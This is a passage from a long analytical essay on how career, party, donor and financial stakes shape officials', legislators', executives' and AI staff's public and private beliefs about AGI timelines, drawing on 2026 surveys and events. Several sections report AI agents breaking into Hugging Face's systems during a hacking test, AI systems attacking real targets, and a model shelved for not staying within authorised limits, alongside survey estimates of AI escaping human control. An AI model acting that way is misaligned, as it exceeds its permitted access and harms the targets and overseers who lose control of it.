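Nobody seems to have measured how much status people gain from believing in imminent AGI. The closest research concerns people who use AI at work. *AI Identity, Empowerment, and Mindfulness in Mitigating Unethical AI Use* (2025) discusses workers who make AI part of their professional identity, and warns that they may come to feel entitled if doing so sets them apart from their colleagues. These workers could gain status from the same technology that threatens a surgeon's status, but we can't infer from this when they expect AGI.

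Like other biases, this one should be smaller when people have more to lose by being wrong. The AI Futures Project publishes probabilities with dates, so anyone can check them later, and its members would lose respect if their forecasts kept turning out wrong. Someone who predicts that AGI is coming soon, without giving a date, can keep the respect of a sympathetic audience for years.

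## What policymakers believe, and what it costs them to say so

In a confidential 2026 survey, American national security practitioners expected AGI by about 2032, much sooner than the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel did. At the start of that year, very few members of Congress had publicly suggested that they expected AGI at all. These findings cover different people, and only the survey answers were confidential. Politicians' careers also give them stronger reasons to keep quiet about AGI than to disbelieve in it, so their silence is not good evidence that they have rejected the forecast because it threatens them.

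### A confidential survey of officials

In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 111 people for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and National Security Council directors.

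Respondents gave the years in which they expected "AGI-like" systems, defined as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains, and "ASI-like" systems, defined as significantly surpassing humans in all domains. For AGI-like systems, 63% expected them by the end of 2032 and 80% by the end of 2035. The median date for ASI-like systems was 2038, although 20 respondents said such systems would never arrive.

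Respondents also estimated the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median was 33%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro 2026) quotes Tkeshelashvili telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" this would happen. The median doesn't support that, since at least half put the chance at 33% or less. Respondents may also have had different events in mind, from an AI agent that escapes from a test for a day to a permanent loss of control. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, which implies that many respondents thought people could lose control of AI without a disaster on that scale.

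The survey's main limitation is its sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. As a result, 93% of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI important. Of the 350 people invited, 239 didn't complete the survey. Even if none of those 239 expected AGI by 2032, about 20% of all those invited did. But the people invited were a selected group, so we can't apply even that lower figure to officials in general. The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the Bryson Gillette poll, supported the study.

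These respondents are a poor test of whether a stake in the status quo keeps people from believing that AGI is close. Many have spent decades in institutions that AGI might disrupt, and they still expect it soon, contrary to a simple version of the self-interest argument. But 85% deal with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. If AGI is close, their expertise becomes more important, so the forecast may raise their standing.

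Respondents thought their colleagues were much less aware than they were of what was coming, and agreed almost unanimously that the national security community underestimates the pace of AI progress. One wrote that it "does not yet feel the AGI", and several blamed habit and an assumption that there would be time to plan. A minority argued instead that AGI is no use as a guide to policy, or that companies define it in ways that attract investment. These comments are evidence of what specialists think about their colleagues, who might have answered quite differently themselves.

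### What members of Congress have said

*What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 review, covered the public statements of every member of Congress. It classed roughly 20 of them as taking AGI seriously. It found no substantial statements about any kind of AI from 151 members.

For the review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's statements, and GPT-4o used the results to score the member on belief in AGI, concern about human extinction and focus on competition with China. The author checked some of the scores by hand and found them reasonable, but warned that they were noisy and that summarising people's beliefs is subjective.

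Some of the judgements rest on very little evidence. The review lists Eric Burlison, a Republican from Missouri, among the believers, and quotes him as saying that AI is likely to become one of the century's most consequential technologies. Someone who thought AGI was impossible could say the same. The review also lists Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, with no quotation, only a note that he recorded a podcast in 2023 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI.

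A low score is even harder to interpret, because it doesn't separate members who doubt AGI from members who haven't mentioned it. If 100 members of Congress expected AGI within ten years and 20 of them had said so, the review would find 20 believers. It would find the same number if only 20 members expected AGI and all of them had said so. Most members have had no particular reason to give a date. A senator on the agriculture committee, for example, may have discussed AI only in connection with crop insurance, so we can't infer her opinion of AGI from her silence about it.

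For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a journalist found enough material to categorise only 256 members, roughly half of Congress. The journalist also emailed every member to check the result. Ten agreed to an interview and 38 sent statements, so about nine in ten did neither. The project sorted members by whether they were positive about AI, not by whether they expected AGI.

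### Four explanations

Sampling could account for much of the difference between the officials and the members of Congress. Almost all the officials had worked on AI policy, while legislators deal with many issues. The survey also began more than three months after the review appeared, and shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at hacking to release widely. Some people who seemed unconcerned in January might have answered differently in May.

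Lack of information and time is another plausible explanation. In *AI can 'kill us'* (Raasch, 2023), lawmakers said that Congress had hardly any experts on AI. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat with a computer science degree, rated his understanding at about five out of ten. Three of the members listed in the review as strongest on AI safety have technical training, which fits this explanation. They are Lieu; Bill Foster, a physicist who worked with neural networks in the 1990s; and Don Beyer, who enrolled in a master's programme in machine learning in his seventies. They may have learned about the forecasts because they understood the field, but people who already took AI seriously are also more likely to enrol in a programme like Beyer's.

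Members with little time depend on whoever comes to explain the subject to them, so campaigners such as ControlAI brief legislators directly, as do companies. A member who believes a lobbyist may be badly informed without wanting to be. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reports that after months of talks with IBM and its allies, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House AI Task Force, said more lawmakers were questioning whether advanced models were dangerous. Several of the officials surveyed in 2026 complained that a government without its own experts can't separate companies' promotion from technical fact.

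Some politicians may keep their beliefs to themselves, as Ruth does at her ministry. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article republished by Rep. Dave Min's office, describes a little-noticed House roundtable in April 2026 where members of both parties sounded more worried than most public debate would suggest. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, had no faith that Congress would act in time. But these members were speaking on the record, soon after the news about Mythos, so they may have become worried recently rather than been hiding an older worry.

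Researchers can study opinions that people conceal by showing a random half of participants four statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I expect AGI within ten years". Participants say only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.1, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, though no participant has revealed their own view. Nobody appears to have run such a study on AGI with legislators or their staff.

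Motivated disbelief is the explanation with the least direct evidence. Sinclair's remark about salaries applies only loosely to politicians, because a senator who privately decides that AGI is coming risks her seat, donors and committee only if she speaks or votes accordingly. Her incentives might still bias her belief in two ways. Defending her party's position every week gives her a reason to collect arguments for it, and some of them may convince her. She also suffers little from being wrong, and the simple model of dread and error allows for a lot of bias in that case.

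Retiring members could help researchers tell whether members stay quiet about AGI because they doubt the forecasts or because they worry about their careers. They get the same briefings as their colleagues but have no further election to win. If they gave the same dates for AGI as other members in a confidential survey but talked about it more in public, career concerns would probably be affecting what members say. If they talked about it more and also gave earlier dates, those concerns might be affecting what members believe too. Researchers would need to allow for age, and for the fact that some members retire to work for companies.

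### Ridicule, party and committees

Politicians who warn about AGI can sound as if they are describing a film, and several seem to expect ridicule for it. In the review of Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders calls fear of AI running the world "science fiction" but adds that it is less outrageous than people may have thought. Senator Richard Blumenthal insists that the future he describes is neither science fiction nor fantasy. Others refer to films deliberately. According to thezvi's *Congress Asks Better Questions*, Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, opened his remarks at a June 2025 hearing with a clip from *The Matrix*. If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a campaigners' collection of statements, quotes an official who refused to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. None of these examples shows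 that a politician has lost votes because of such ridicule.

For Republicans, at least, breaking with the party is a more definite political risk. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (September 2026) attributed the lack of agreement in Congress partly to President Trump's continued opposition to regulation. A Republican who calls for strict rules therefore disagrees with a president of her own party, who can also veto any resulting bill. But the January review found no clear party difference in whether members took AGI seriously. The parties did differ at the extremes of concern about human extinction, where most of the members were Democrats. If party loyalty influences what Republicans say about AI, it seems to affect how dangerous they say it is more than whether they take AGI seriously.

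Committee chairs have their own status at stake. After the November elections, John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a Senate select committee on AI, and House Democrats were considering one too. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the same article, he hoped that both parties could agree on how to address catastrophic risk. Cruz may simply think that his committee does the job better. But a chair can also believe in the danger and still resist a plan that would reduce her authority, so this resistance isn't evidence of disbelief.

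### Donors and the November elections

The AI industry also gave politicians a financial reason to be careful. Leading the Future, which wanted light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It is a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the group followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 strategy of building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favour regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the aim was to intimidate lawmakers out of "sticking their necks out on AI safety" (Daily Caller News Foundation, *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*).

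Such a threat can work without much spending, since a candidate who keeps quiet never becomes a target. Its effect is hard to measure because its successes leave no record of money spent.

Leading the Future's threat was most visible in New York, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law and was running for Congress. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter regulation and has funding from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent about $15 million supporting him. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports both figures. Because Bores had nearly twice as much AI money behind him as against him, it is hard to blame his defeat on the industry's spending alone, or to conclude from it that writing AI laws ends careers.

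The general election in November gave legislators different reasons to worry.

| Network | What it wanted | Spending in the midterms | Candidates who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light federal regulation | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |
| Public First | Stricter regulation | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's success rate is high partly because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The industry's riskier bets mostly failed. In the largest, two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing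 Graham, who lost*). White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency groups together and found that their side had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the next morning.

Those defeats don't prove that AI money hurts candidates. Democrats did well across the country and the industry's riskiest bets were on Republicans, so many of those candidates would probably have lost anyway. To isolate the effect, we would have to compare similar candidates in similar districts with and without the industry's money.

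Legislators will draw conclusions from the polls anyway. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). NDTV Profit reports that two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good, and quotes Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative as saying that members would now fear voters much more than pro-AI spending. Candidates backed by the industry did not always support its policies. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he endorsed state regulation that its funders opposed.

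Now that criticising AI is popular, more members should speak up if incentives had been keeping them quiet, but some will also criticise it without believing the forecasts. Most voters' complaints were about electricity, jobs and local data centres. A member can satisfy these voters by opposing a data centre, without mentioning AGI.

### AGI as a race with China

Some members of Congress accept that very powerful AI is coming but discuss it almost entirely as a contest with China. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members who take AGI seriously, and its notes describe seven of them as only or mostly concerned about losing that race. Those seven include six of the ten Republicans on the list and one of the eleven Democrats and independents.

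This could be a case of solution aversion. The danger that AI escapes human control is a reason for regulation or a slowdown, which many Republicans dislike. The danger that China builds powerful AI first is a reason to build faster and remove restrictions, which many of them already want to do. Someone whose judgment was influenced by these remedies would accept the forecast of powerful AI, take the Chinese threat seriously and doubt the threat from the technology itself.

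The evidence is also consistent with other explanations. China is a competitor, and a member could weigh the evidence fairly and conclude that China is the greater danger. Talking about China may be the safest way for a Republican to raise AGI at all, in which case it reflects the political risk of speaking and not a biased belief. The setting gave members another reason to talk about China. The House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held the hearing where Krishnamoorthi showed his film clip, and stated in the title that American AI "must lead".

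At that hearing, several people raised both concerns. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reports that Krishnamoorthi said neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until it was known to be safe. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025) reports that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, described the risks of AI systems automating AI research and the danger of letting China do it first. Mark Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, told the committee that America should dominate through "deregulation and acceleration", but he also said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" and that a treaty might be needed.

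The classification is also shaky. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, is the only non-Republican classed in the review as mostly concerned with the race. Two months after the review appeared, she introduced a bill to restrict how the military uses AI in lethal force, surveillance and nuclear weapons. Researchers could test for solution aversion by giving congressional staff the same evidence that AI might escape control, and telling half of them that the remedy was a pause and the other half that it was a large programme of American security research. If Republican staff found the evidence weaker when the proposed remedy was a pause, the remedy would be affecting their belief.

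### After the incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic and others disclosed further incidents in which AI systems had attacked real targets. The Institute for Security and Technology had closed its survey just before the Hugging Face attack became public, so its respondents reported their worries about control before the most striking evidence for them appeared.

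Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that, in response to the attack, a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, prepared an investigation, and Sanders organised a closed-door briefing for members of both parties, according to LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

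The most serious attempt at a law, however, followed the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who left in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. LaCasse cites people close to the talks who say Coxon's warning was the main reason Cruz, Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Senate leader John Thune began to negotiate a bill.

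An official responding only to evidence should have learned more from the July attack than from the resignation. The attack showed what AI agents could do, whereas researchers at AI companies had been warning about extinction for years. Yet the resignation prompted negotiations, which suggests that public attention mattered at least as much as new information, perhaps because it made the subject safer to raise. But Congress is usually in recess in August, so some members may have been reacting to both events when they returned. Hubinger's statement also gave them new information about how seriously people inside a leading company took the danger.

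Lieu's record shows how a politician's position on legislation can change more than his belief that AI might be dangerous. In 2023 he said that AI could kill us. While co-chairing the House AI Task Force, he said that being scared of advanced models wasn't enough, and that he would need to know what harm a law was meant to stop. After Coxon resigned, he repeated a call for a federal law requiring "kill switches", which would let companies shut down their systems.

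Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by mid-September the chance to act before the election had almost gone. Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing their leaders for a vote on a separate bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, the talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint bill before the election.

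The White House changed its approach less than Congress did. In September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord to have internal and external auditors assess safety. He continued to encourage the industry to police itself. Some of those executives had called for government supervision, so Trump was offering less regulation than parts of the industry said they would accept.

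By December, members of Congress were discussing the subject much more openly. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, independent testing, compulsory incident reports and kill switches, with no agreement on which should become law. Sanders called AI development a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose leaders included Moran and Beyer.

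The new Congress will make members' beliefs easier to judge because some will have to vote. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans even if they were united. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, so at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans would have to join them. A Republican who voted to override would be defying the president and risking the industry's money. Such a vote would be stronger evidence of conviction than a speech, though in a district with many angry voters it might also be the safest way to keep the seat.

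## Executives, and others who gain when the forecasts are believed

Many executives would profit if AI could do their employees' work, so they may not have a motive to doubt the forecasts. In confidential surveys, they still expect AI to change their firms very little over the next few years, but in public they often sound much more ambitious. The leaders of AI companies stand to gain more than almost anyone from other people's belief in AGI, so it's hard to tell what they believe themselves.

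### What executives expect

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to their firm's employment or productivity over the past three years. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) asked nearly 750 American financial executives similar questions. The consultancies KPMG and McKinsey also ran surveys. Axios reports KPMG's results in *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026), and Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) report McKinsey's in *The state of AI in 2026*.

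| Survey | Who answered | What they expected AI to do to jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | Cut employment at their own firms by 0.7% over three years |
| Baslandze and colleagues, November 2025–January 2026 | American financial executives | Cut total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026 |
| KPMG, in Axios, March 2026 | Chief executives of large American companies | 9% planned job cuts because of AI in 2026, and 55% expected to hire more |
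| McKinsey, in Tinkoff and colleagues, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels of their organisations | 39% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year |

The 0.7% fall that executives expected by the end of 2028 is compatible with the median forecast of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which puts AGI decades away. It is hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's forecast of a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Firms might adopt such AI slowly, but executives who took that forecast seriously would surely expect a bigger change. However, the executives answered almost a year before the project published this forecast, when its dates were later.

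Yotzov and colleagues' survey also couldn't record a dramatic expectation. The largest fall in employment that executives could choose was "more than 5%", which the researchers counted as 7.5%. An executive who expected to lose half her staff therefore counted the same as one who expected to lose 6%. Only 8% chose that answer, and if all of them had meant half their staff, the average would have been a fall of about 4%. Another 63% expected no effect on employment. Some of them may have seen a small chance of a very large change and reported only what they thought most likely, because the question didn't ask for probabilities.

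These executives are reasonably good at ordinary forecasts. In one comparison, firms that expected 10 percentage points more employment growth than others later had about 5 points more. But that comparison covers years when no technology transformed the economy, and Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from the recent past could lead to major errors about AI.

McKinsey's surveys suggest that people inside companies have expected AI to cut jobs sooner than it has, so they don't seem to be in denial about its effects. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. A year later, 14% said it had done so, yet the share expecting cuts in the following year rose to 39%. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern, so a change in who responded doesn't explain it. Only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organisation's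 operating profit, about the same as the year before.

Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed about 3,000 American employees, who expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over three years, while American executives expected it to fall by 1.2%. Employees also expected a smaller productivity gain than executives did (0.9% compared with 2.3%). Each group expected roughly what would suit it, as the stakes hypothesis predicts. Familiarity with AI probably does not explain the difference, since both groups used it for just under two hours a week. But executives decide how many people to hire, so they know more about their firms' plans. British firms that foresaw cuts expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people, which existing staff might not notice for some time.

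### Could AI do an executive's job?

Nearly half of the chief executives surveyed by the online education company edX thought AI could replace most or all of their role, according to Fortune (2023). Many executives welcomed the idea because they thought it would give them more time to lead people. They seem to have imagined keeping their position while handing over their tasks, which is harder for workers such as translators to imagine.

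More recent surveys suggest that chief executives worry about losing their jobs to other people. Florian Douetteau, who runs the AI software company Dataiku, said they feared being replaced by a more "AI-first" successor if they moved too slowly, according to Fortune (2025). In the survey he was discussing, half of chief executives thought AI could replace three or four members of their executive team for strategic planning. Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* reports a later poll of 900 chief executives, 80% of whom said their job was at risk if AI failed at their company. In the United States, 72% said their board was pressing them for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier, according to Dataiku's *Global AI Confessions Report* (2026). Dataiku profits when executives feel this pressure, but BCG's *AI Radar 2026* (2026) also found that half of 640 chief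 executives thought their job depended on getting AI right.

Executives therefore stand to gain from AI as shareholders and lose from it as employees, and the balance depends on how much of the company they own. A hired chief executive might have $10 million in shares and expect to earn $1 million a year for another ten years. If AI takes over clerical work and the share price rises by 20%, she gains $2 million. If AI can also do her job, she could lose $10 million in pay, and the share price would have to double to make up for it. A founder on the same salary with $500 million in shares would need a rise of only 2%.

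On these figures, a hired executive has a motive to believe that AI will soon be able to replace her clerks but not her. Baslandze and colleagues found a similar pattern among financial executives, who most often expected AI to replace office and administrative work and to improve analytical and managerial work. These executives may simply have been right about what AI could do in 2025. Founders and hired executives in the same industry see the same tools, so if the hired executives gave later dates than the founders for AI that could run a company, their stake would be a likelier explanation.

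### What executives tell investors

IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that 95% of sentences about AI on these calls, where executives present results to investors, indicated that productivity was rising. Yet 89% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed reported no effect on productivity. Both figures can be true because firms with no gains may not mention AI. But an investor who heard only the calls would have a very misleading picture of the typical firm.

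*AI Washing* (Li, 2025) gives more direct evidence that executives' stakes affect what they say. Li studied 721 American public companies outside the technology industry from 2016 to 2024. She used a language model to find managers' claims about current AI investment, and counted AI jobs from employees' résumés. Companies that talked more about AI didn't hire more AI staff, even two years later. Talking about AI was associated with a brief rise in the share price, but companies that talked without hiring did worse over the following 180 trading days. Managers whose wealth depended more on the share price were more likely to talk more about AI without hiring. Li's evidence concerns claims about existing investments, so it doesn't show whether these managers believed forecasts of AGI.

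Executives may also exaggerate AI's role when they lay people off. Companies attributed 112,000 job losses to AI in roughly the first seven months of 2026, according to the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (The Irish Times, 2026). The research firm Oxford Economics suspected that some companies were presenting ordinary layoffs as the result of AI, because this "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to past over-hiring (Fortune, 2026).

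Investors often failed to reward companies for AI-related announcements. In the past year, fewer than half of these announcements were followed by a rise in the company's share price the next day, and over the following 30 trading days the companies' shares did almost 10% worse than the Nasdaq index. Many were software companies whose shares had already fallen, so the announcements may not have caused the poor performance. Executives may still remember the successes better. For example, shares in the shoe company Allbirds soared after it announced a move into AI (Dhanorkar, 2026, *Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot*).

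An executive who praises AI to investors may therefore expect very little from it. Anyone who compared these public remarks with Ruth's silence would think the executive was the one who believed the forecasts.

### The argument that AGI talk is marketing

AI companies spend enormous sums before they earn them back, so they need investors who expect their future products to be far more valuable than their current ones. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that this investment depends heavily on the promise of AGI, and that policymakers should be suspicious of companies that make it. The promise is convenient because AGI is defined so loosely that a company can present almost any improvement as a step towards it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has defined AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft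 AI has defined it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million.

To show that the promise is also doubtful, Salvaggio cites a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. But the question was about method, not timing, so a researcher who expected someone to find a better method within three years could have given the same answer as one who expected AGI in 2100.

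The commercial motive is a good reason to give companies' claims less weight, as Tom does when he halves the weight of a study by a company raising money. It doesn't show that the claims are false or insincere. Salvaggio also observes that people who work on AGI are self-selected, because few would train for a career they thought impossible or undesirable. This could explain why belief and financial interest go together in AI companies. People who already expected AGI may have founded or joined these companies because of that belief, and acquired their shares afterwards.

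The marketing argument is weaker for warnings that AI could cause human extinction than for claims about what AI will do. Some critics say these warnings also advertise how powerful the products are. If so, we would expect the leaders of other large technology companies to have issued them too, but most played the danger down. In 2018 Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. In 2023 Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips AI companies need, compared the technology to a microwave oven. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said the same year that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".

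Nadella nevertheless thought AI could be bigger than the industrial revolution, which is roughly the definition of transformative AI. He was promoting the economic part of the forecast while dismissing the alarming part. The large companies' behaviour is therefore good evidence that extinction warnings aren't an obvious way to sell AI, but it doesn't rebut Salvaggio's complaint, which is about promises of AGI.

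Sam Altman's statements also fit poorly with the idea that warnings are advertising. In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023, when OpenAI had a very popular product, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. If warnings sold products, he should have warned more once he had products to sell. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been addressing different people. A new laboratory could use a warning to attract worried researchers and donors, while a large company has to reassure customers and regulators.

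### What a pause can show

In the summer and autumn of 2026, some AI companies appeared to act against their financial interest. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until late August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests. That month Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators inside AI companies and for the industry to coordinate its pace. Altman agreed that the pace needed managing.

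These actions are better evidence of what companies believe than speeches are, because a company loses something by taking them. But a company that doubted the danger might also have found them worthwhile. Suppose any company that pauses loses *k* and gains *r*, for example through fewer lawsuits and better relations with regulators. A company that believes its systems are dangerous also gains *v*, the value it places on avoiding the harm. That company pauses if *r* + *v* is greater than *k*, while a company that doubts the danger pauses only if *r* alone is greater than *k*. A pause therefore distinguishes between them only when *k* is more than *r* but less than *r* + *v*.

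If *k* is $100 million, *r* is $60 million and *v* is $200 million, only the believer pauses. If a public scandal raises *r* to $150 million, the non-believer pauses too. OpenAI was in roughly the second situation in August, when Congress and state attorneys general were already responding to the attack. The same pause a month before the attack would have been much better evidence of conviction.

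A pause in training also costs a company less than it may seem to, because the company can keep selling its current model. Shelving a finished model is more expensive, as rivals can win customers in the meantime. OpenAI's reason for shelving one was also unflattering, because the model didn't stay within its limits. Few customers would be impressed by that, whereas a company can boast that a model is too powerful to release. A publicity stunt is therefore unlikely, though a company might hold back such a model simply because it was a poor product.

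Even a sincere pause may reveal little about when a company expects AGI. An engineer who thinks AGI is fifty years away would still want to stop an AI system that is breaking into other companies' computers. The pauses are evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic took the dangers of their existing systems seriously.

Calls for a coordinated slowdown are more closely connected to the forecasts, because the case for slowing an entire industry is stronger if much more powerful systems are coming soon. A company also gives up less in a coordinated slowdown than by slowing down alone. If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead, and outside evaluators may be a heavier burden for small competitors. Amodei committed Anthropic to act alone on only one of the steps in his essay, the use of outside evaluators. A sincere company might do the same, since slowing down by itself could hand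 the lead to a less careful rival without making anyone safer.

Company leaders don't always support the restrictions their warnings seem to call for. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the election campaign for light federal regulation. He may want light rules because he thinks they are wiser, or because he thinks a national slowdown would benefit China. But anyone who treats the pauses as evidence of OpenAI's sincerity should also consider his donations.

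### The employees' letter

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for slower AI development. Many of these companies' employees receive part of their pay in shares, whose value depends largely on how quickly AI improves and how widely people use it, so they had a financial reason not to sign. That employees signed anyway suggests that financial interest alone does not decide what people in the industry say. They signed two months before Amodei's essay, when they had less reason to expect their employers' approval.

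The amount of money at stake can make signing the letter look more costly than it was. Imagine an employee with $2 million in shares who thinks a slowdown would reduce their value by 30%, or $600,000. If her signature raises the chance of a slowdown by one in 100,000, her expected loss from signing is $6. A person can therefore support a policy that would cost her a fortune and expect to lose little money by saying so. The risk to her career probably mattered more, since a manager could hold the letter against her. She might also gain respect from colleagues who share her concerns.

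Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September is stronger evidence of conviction, because he was certain to lose his salary there. But he too benefited, by getting attention from a very large audience. And sincerity doesn't make him or the signatories right. They had passed through the filter that Salvaggio describes, so even before they took their jobs, they were probably more inclined than other engineers to expect powerful AI.

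A company could learn more by surveying all its employees confidentially and comparing each person's answers with their shareholdings and whether they signed. Even if employees with large holdings expected less danger, the shares might not have influenced their beliefs, because people who expect danger may sell theirs.

### Investors, researchers and safety organisations

An investor may buy shares in an AI company because she expects other investors to become more optimistic about AGI, even if she doubts that it is coming. Suppose a share will be worth $500 if AI transforms the economy and $100 if it doesn't. If other investors put the chance of transformation at 25%, they will value the share at $200. An investor who puts the chance at 10% will value it at only $140, but she may still pay $200 if she thinks the others will soon raise their estimate to 40%, which would raise their valuation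 to $260. Once she owns the share, she also has a reason to encourage their optimism. Holding it until the outcome is known would be better evidence of her belief, because she couldn't profit by selling to someone more optimistic.

Professional investors seem to look beyond companies' claims about AI. Li found that funds specialising in AI were more likely to own companies that employed more AI staff, and that they discounted talk about AI that a company's hiring did not support. Investors can check such claims against a company's workforce, but they have no similar way to check a prediction about AGI, so talk may have more influence on whether they believe it.

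Some of the 76% of AI researchers who doubted that current approaches would produce AGI had a stake in that answer. Many academics work on other approaches and can't afford the computers that companies use, so their research might matter less if scaling up current systems were enough. However, AI researchers are also sometimes accused of promoting AGI because excitement brings their field money and students, and by that reasoning the 76% were arguing against their own interest. To judge how these interests applied to each researcher, we would need to know their methods and sources of funding.

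Organisations that warn about AI also depend on the forecasts. Donors have more reason to support them if the danger is large and close, and their leaders gain influence when more people share their concern. It isn't entirely clear which dates this incentive favours, because a very early one can make a ten-year research programme look pointless. Some of their staff could earn more at AI companies, and turning down that pay suggests they are sincere about the danger but, like the companies' pauses, is much weaker evidence for any particular date.

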